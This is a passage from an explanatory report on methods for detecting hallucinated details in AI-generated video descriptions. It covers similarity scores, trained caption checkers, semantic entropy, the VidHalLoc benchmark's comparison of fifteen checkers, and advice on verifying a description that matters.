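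- For each word, it finds the most similar frame and averages these similarities over the words (P). For each frame, it finds the most similar word and averages over the frames (R). The fine-grained score is 2PR / (P + R), and unusual words such as "tea" count for more than common ones such as "the".
- It also compares one vector for the whole sentence with the average of all the frame vectors. The final score is the mean of this similarity and the fine-grained score.

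To test the method, Shi and colleagues took 1,900 true paragraphs about videos and made a false version of each by swapping in a similar but wrong thing, such as a cat for a dog. The fine-grained score was higher for the true paragraph in 90.32 percent of pairs and the combined score in 89.47 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

That test is easier than detecting errors in practice, because a user has only one description and no second version to compare it with. Suppose "tea" has a similarity of 0.28 with its best-matching frame and "coffee" has 0.26. In a ten-word sentence with equal weights, swapping the words changes the average by only 0.002. That difference is enough to rank the true sentence first, but scores vary much more between videos, so no fixed cut-off could separate true sentences from false ones.

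### Training a model on false captions

Bansal, Bitton and colleagues (2023), in *VideoCon*, trained a model specifically to judge whether a video supports a caption. They had a language model alter true captions in one of seven ways, such as replacing an object, changing an attribute or reversing the order of events. They then fine-tuned an existing video-language model on about 115,000 pairs of a video and a true or false caption. The resulting detector, Owl-Con, answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the video entails the caption. Its score is

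support = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

The table gives the chance, in percent, that a random true caption scores higher than a random false one. This measure is called ROC-AUC, and random guessing gives 50.

| Model | Machine-written false captions | Human-written false captions | Harder human-written ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.2 | 66.8 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuned with unrelated captions as the false ones | 59.7 | 68.9 | 65.5 |
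| Owl-Con | 84.6 | 78.3 | 74.4 |

Training on unrelated captions barely helped, so the gain came from training on captions that were almost right. On the human-written captions, which describe videos from a dataset not used in training, Owl-Con's lead over the original model shrank from 27 points to about 11. In one failure, it accepted both a true caption about a woman putting her hair in a bun and a false one about her putting it in a braid.

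### Checking one fact at a time

A single score for a whole description doesn't show which word is wrong. *FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits the text into facts and checks each one. It first arranges the facts in a graph that records how they depend on each other. For example, "the jacket is blue" depends on there being a jacket. The method then generates questions from the graph, verifies the facts using a model that answers questions about video, and combines the results into a score.

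This design can use any video model as its checker, so it can improve as those models do. But it also adds a splitting step, which can fail. If that step drops the word "blue", no later step will check the colour.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Another approach ignores the content of the video and looks at how much a model's answers vary. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so that "tea" and "she is drinking tea" count as the same answer, and then measures how spread out the groups are:

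SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model answers the question about the drink in the invented clip five times, with coffee three times, tea once and beer once. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95 nats.

Five different answers would give the maximum entropy, 1.61 nats (the unit when the formula uses natural logarithms). The woman is drinking tea, so if the model answers "coffee" all five times, it is wrong even though the entropy is 0, which normally signals a reliable answer.

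In *VideoHEDGE*, Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 490 soccer clips of three to six seconds. For each question, a model gives one answer with little randomness, then up to ten more varied answers about the original clip and the same number about copies with altered colours and added noise. The method groups the answers by meaning and calculates three scores, including semantic entropy and RadFlag, the share of varied answers that differ in meaning from the first one.

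VideoHEDGE's entropy formula weights each answer by its probability and then applies an exponential that favours large groups, rather than using simple shares. If the five answers about the drink were equally probable, coffee would get 79 percent of the weight instead of 60, and the entropy would be 0.67 nats.

The third score, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), also uses the answers to the noisy copies. It calculates

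VASE = SE(softmax(2 × clean shares − noisy shares)),

where softmax turns the results into shares that add up to one. Suppose all the answers to the clean clip are "coffee", but two of five answers to the noisy copies are "tea". With simple shares, coffee gets 2 × 1 − 0.6 = 1.4 and tea gets 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Softmax converts these to 0.86 and 0.14, and VASE is 0.41 nats. The noise has exposed a doubt that the clean answers hid.

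Gautam and colleagues describe VASE as high when answers are uncertain and unstable, but it can be low even when answers are unstable. If all five noisy answers changed to "tea", VASE would fall to 0.19 nats. A low value could make sense in this case, since an answer that disappears when the picture gets worse probably depended on the picture.

The researchers tested three models with about seven billion parameters each. A language model marked the answers by comparing them with the correct ones. The table gives ROC-AUC on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Event" means naming the main event in the clip, and "question" means answering a specific question about it.

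| Model | Answers marked wrong | Semantic entropy, event / question | VASE, event / question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2,578 of 2,920 | 0.495 / 0.558 | 0.577 / 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2,461 of 2,920 | 0.618 / 0.595 | 0.621 / 0.640 |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on soccer | 1,381 of 2,920 | 0.532 / 0.514 | 0.635 / 0.631 |

These scores come from a strict grouping method, in which a second model checks whether two answers imply each other. A faster method that compares sentence vectors gave similar results for the soccer model. The best VASE score in any setting was 0.671, which means that VASE rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one about two times in three.

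Plain semantic entropy detected errors about as well as guessing for two of the three models, most likely because the models often repeat the same wrong answer, as in the coffee example. Fine-tuning on soccer roughly halved the number of wrong answers but hardly made the remaining ones easier to detect.

Raising the frame size from 128 × 72 to 656 × 369 pixels helped more than the detector did, reducing the soccer model's wrong event labels from 1,146 to 519 out of 1,460.

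### VidHalLoc's test of fifteen checkers

The simplest method is to show a general video-language model the clip and one claim, and ask whether the video supports it. Chen and colleagues compared this method with dedicated detectors in VidHalLoc, which they released in September 2026. VidHalLoc contains 2,000 samples from 1,090 videos, with 250 for each of the eight kinds of error listed near the start of the report.

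Each sample has a question, a true answer and a false answer that differs in one detail. In one sample, the true answer has people riding horses through shallow water, and the false one has them leading the horses. A checker judges the two answers separately and, under paired scoring, earns credit only if both verdicts are right, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

AI agents watched the videos, wrote the answers and checked them. People then audited 800 samples, and the error category matched one author's own label in 98.75 percent of them. Using AI agents may make the test somewhat easy for AI checkers, because details that video models can't detect probably didn't become test questions.

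Chen and colleagues ran the comparison on 800 of the 2,000 samples, 100 from each category. General models and video agents (systems that search a video with several tools) had to reply "accept" or "reject" to each answer, and to reject it if the evidence was insufficient. The researchers used 100 other samples to choose one fixed cut-off for each dedicated detector.

| Checker | True answers accepted | False answers rejected | Both right |
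|---|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.25 percent | 84.63 percent | 83.63 percent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.50 percent | 84.50 percent | 81.00 percent |
| GPT-5 | 83.63 percent | 92.75 percent | 79.50 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.88 percent | 83.38 percent | 73.00 percent |
| InternVL3.5 | 90.88 percent | 72.13 percent | 64.88 percent |
| Gemma 4 12B | 55.88 percent | 94.88 percent | 52.63 percent |
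| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 98.13 percent | 48.00 percent | 46.75 percent |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 72.38 percent | 25.63 percent | 2.13 percent |
| **Video agents** | | | |
| Deep Video Discovery | 88.38 percent | 81.00 percent | 71.50 percent |
| VideoHV-Agent | 80.75 percent | 53.13 percent | 39.75 percent |
| VideoAgent | 36.63 percent | 89.75 percent | 31.50 percent |
| **Dedicated detectors** | | | |
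| FIFA | 44.25 percent | 88.88 percent | 34.63 percent |
| Owl-Con | 67.50 percent | 59.25 percent | 33.13 percent |
| PAC-S | 47.75 percent | 56.88 percent | 7.25 percent |
| EMScore | 66.63 percent | 37.13 percent | 6.50 percent |

The best dedicated detector got 34.63 percent of the samples right, while Gemini-3-Flash got 83.63 percent. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that people can run on their own hardware, came close to Gemini. Newer models now exist, so the best current score is probably higher.

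EMScore and PAC-S, another similarity score, did worse than guessing because their scores for the true and false answers were so close that both fell on the same side of the cut-off about 90 percent of the time. Even when the test compared the two scores directly, without a cut-off, EMScore gave the true answer a higher score in only 61.75 percent of samples, compared with 90 percent in its original test.

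Results at the fixed cut-off also understate how well FIFA tells true answers from false ones. FIFA gave the true answer the higher score in 74.94 percent of samples, counting ties as half, but more than half of the true answers scored below its cut-off of 0.8.

The gap between general models and dedicated detectors partly reflects their age. EMScore and PAC-S use a small version of CLIP, from 2021, and Owl-Con builds on a model from 2023. But FIFA checked its facts with the much newer Qwen2.5-VL-72B and still rejected most true answers. The fault could lie in how FIFA splits the text, in the checking or in the cut-off, but Chen and colleagues didn't test these separately.

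### Existence, category and attribute errors

The dedicated detectors' results differ a lot between kinds of error. The table shows how often each detector got both answers right, with 100 samples per category.

| Detector | Existence (an invented suitcase) | Category (coffee for tea) | Attribute (blue for green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl-Con | 67 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| FIFA | 39 percent | 36 percent | 44 percent |
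| PAC-S | 1 percent | 16 percent | 15 percent |
| EMScore | 4 percent | 15 percent | 8 percent |

With so few samples, most of these figures for Owl-Con and FIFA could be off by about ten points either way. Owl-Con's lead on existence errors is large enough to be real, but the differences between the two on category and attribute errors could be due to chance. Owl-Con is much better at detecting a described suitcase that isn't in the video than at detecting tea described as coffee.

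On attributes, FIFA scored the true answer higher in 87.5 percent of samples, but got both verdicts right in only 44 percent. It can often identify which of two colours fits better, but a user who has only the description won't have the right colour to compare with the one described.

General models did much better on errors about static details. The published averages imply that Gemini-3-Flash got both answers right in about 94 percent of samples across the five static categories (existence, category, quantity, attribute and spatial relation). It scored 67 percent on errors about actions, order and camera movement. GPT-5 scored about 87 percent on the static categories and 66 percent on the others. A strong general model therefore has a good chance of catching a wrong colour or drink when the object is clearly visible, but it is less likely to detect that a description puts two events in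 the wrong order.

### From test scores to useful warnings

Most claims in a good description are true, so a checker that often rejects true claims will produce mostly false alarms. The table applies the VidHalLoc rates to a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 of which are false.

| Checker | False claims flagged, of 100 | True claims flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85 | 16 |
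| GPT-5 | 93 | 147 |
| FIFA | 89 | 502 |

GPT-5 would find eight more errors than Gemini-3-Flash, but it would also wrongly flag 131 more true claims, which a user would have to check. FIFA would flag more than half of all claims. Software that automatically deleted flagged claims would remove the true ones too, leaving omissions in the description.

Real errors may be harder to catch than the false answers in VidHalLoc, so these figures may overstate how well detectors work in practice. The test's errors are deliberate edits, while a model's own errors are details that were plausible enough for it to generate after processing the video. Chen and colleagues also note that a real description may contain several errors that affect each other.

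### Ranking answers by how reliable they are

A detector can rank answers instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, so that a person checks the most doubtful ones first. Ren and Chandra tested this in September 2026 with multiple-choice questions about videos. Three open models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-2) answered each question with four samplings of the video: evenly spaced frames, slightly shifted frames, more frames, and frames in reverse order.

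A small statistical model then used the twelve sets of option probabilities to estimate whether each original answer was right. The researchers trained it on questions with known answers about half of the videos and tested it on the other half. The method never changes an answer, so accuracy stays the same and only the ranking can improve.

The researchers measured the ranking by going down the list from the most trusted answer to the least:

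AURC = (1/N) × Σ (errors among the first j answers / j),

where N is the number of answers and the sum runs over j from 1 to N. Suppose one of four answers is wrong. If it comes last, AURC is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/4) / 4, or 0.06. If it comes first, AURC is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or 0.52. Lower is better.

The new method reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) by 16.64 percent on HERBench, which has long videos, and by 18.87 percent on Perception Test, which has short ones, compared with ranking answers by each model's own probability. If a user kept only the more trusted half of the answers, the error rate would fall from 37.3 to 30.8 percent on HERBench and from 14.8 to 8.3 percent on Perception Test.

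Most of the gain came from consulting other models:

| Evidence used | Answers needed per question | AURC reduction, HERBench | AURC reduction, Perception Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, four samplings | 4 | 1.68 percent | 1.74 percent |
| Three models, one sampling | 3 | 14.11 percent | 18.29 percent |
| Three models, two samplings | 6 | 16.51 percent | 19.72 percent |
| Three models, four samplings | 12 | 16.64 percent | 19.57 percent |

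(The last row gives the learned score for all three models. The 18.87 percent result is slightly lower because a safety check kept InternVL3.5's original ranking on Perception Test.)

On HERBench, ranking answers only by how stable they were across repeated samples from one model was worse than doing nothing, raising AURC by 15 percent. This fits the VideoHEDGE results. Getting the same answer repeatedly from one model is little evidence that the answer is right, but a different model's answer adds some.

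### Errors that several models share

Comparing answers from different models can't reveal an error that all of them make. On 55.6 percent of Ren and Chandra's questions about videos that contradict common expectations, all three models gave the same wrong answer. The models also assigned high probabilities to their wrong answers, averaging 0.73 to 0.92. Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 16 changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

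A cup of tea in a hotel lobby is much less surprising than the events in those videos, but three models could still all answer "coffee" when the tea bag's tag is hard to see.

The risk of a shared error is probably greatest when the checker and the describer are the same model. If both receive the same ten frames and the tea tag appears only between those frames, the checker can't find the error, however well it reasons. A model may also judge its own style leniently, as Gemini seemed to do when it judged captions for Khedia and colleagues. VidHalLoc doesn't measure this risk because none of its checkers judged their own descriptions.

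Very different methods can fail on the same video. In one VidHalLoc sample, the camera pans right from a goat pen towards a boy, and the false answer says it zooms in. None of the fifteen checkers classified both answers correctly, and GPT-5 got both wrong.

### Costs and new footage

Similarity scores take little compute because CLIP processes each frame only once. A general model that checks claims separately needs one call per claim. To check an eight-claim description of the invented clip, Gemini 4 at its default settings would process the same 950 tokens of pictures and sound eight times, or 7,600 tokens in all. That is manageable for one clip, but the total would be large for a service that describes every event on millions of home cameras.

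Methods based on repeated answers take more computation. With ten noisy copies, VideoHEDGE needs 21 answers per question. Grouping the answers with sentence vectors took 12 to 135 seconds per sample in tests, and the stricter method took more than 1,000 seconds with nine noisy copies. Ren and Chandra's full method needs twelve answers and 168 frames per question. Their results suggest that six answers would work almost as well, but they found this only after seeing the test results, so it needs a new test.

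A detector that works on one set of videos may also fail on another. An earlier version of Ren and Chandra's method, which didn't use correct answers from the new videos, reduced AURC by 10.95 percent on one dataset and 19.81 percent on another. On a third, with 3,200 questions, the reduction was only 0.09 percent, and the ranking got worse for one model. The new videos had looked similar to the old ones in the features the method measured.

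That failure is why the final version requires labelled examples from the new footage. When the researchers labelled only 20 percent of the Perception Test videos, 1 of 60 trials used a score that made the ranking 15.95 percent worse. Even with half the videos labelled, the ranking got 18.60 percent worse on one of HERBench's twelve tasks. A company that wanted to use such a detector on doorbell cameras would need to label a good sample of doorbell clips first, and check each kind of error it cares about separately.

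### Checking a description that matters

For a person who can see the video, it helps to check the few details that matter directly, by asking the model when each one appears and pausing the video there at full size. The model may also give the wrong time, as Gemini did for the JPMorgan logo it reported in a news broadcast, but that is quick to discover.

Someone who can't see the video, or has too much footage to watch, can ask the model about one detail at a time, each in a new conversation. The question shouldn't suggest an answer. "What is she drinking, and what in the video shows it? Say so if you can't tell" is better than "Is she drinking coffee?" because the model is asked for evidence that another person could check and is allowed to say it can't tell. The reason it gives isn't proof, since it can invent that too.

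Showing the model a short clip around the relevant moment, with more frames per second and a higher resolution, may help more than asking it another question. The clip might let the model use evidence that the first description missed. Resolution is likely to matter most for a label or a tea tag.

Users can also ask a model from a different company, without showing it the first description. If the two models disagree about the drink, the user should treat the drink as unknown. If they agree, the answer is more likely to be right, but both may have guessed based on what is usual. For a medicine dose or a report of a stranger in the house, a person should check the label or the recording before anyone acts on the description.
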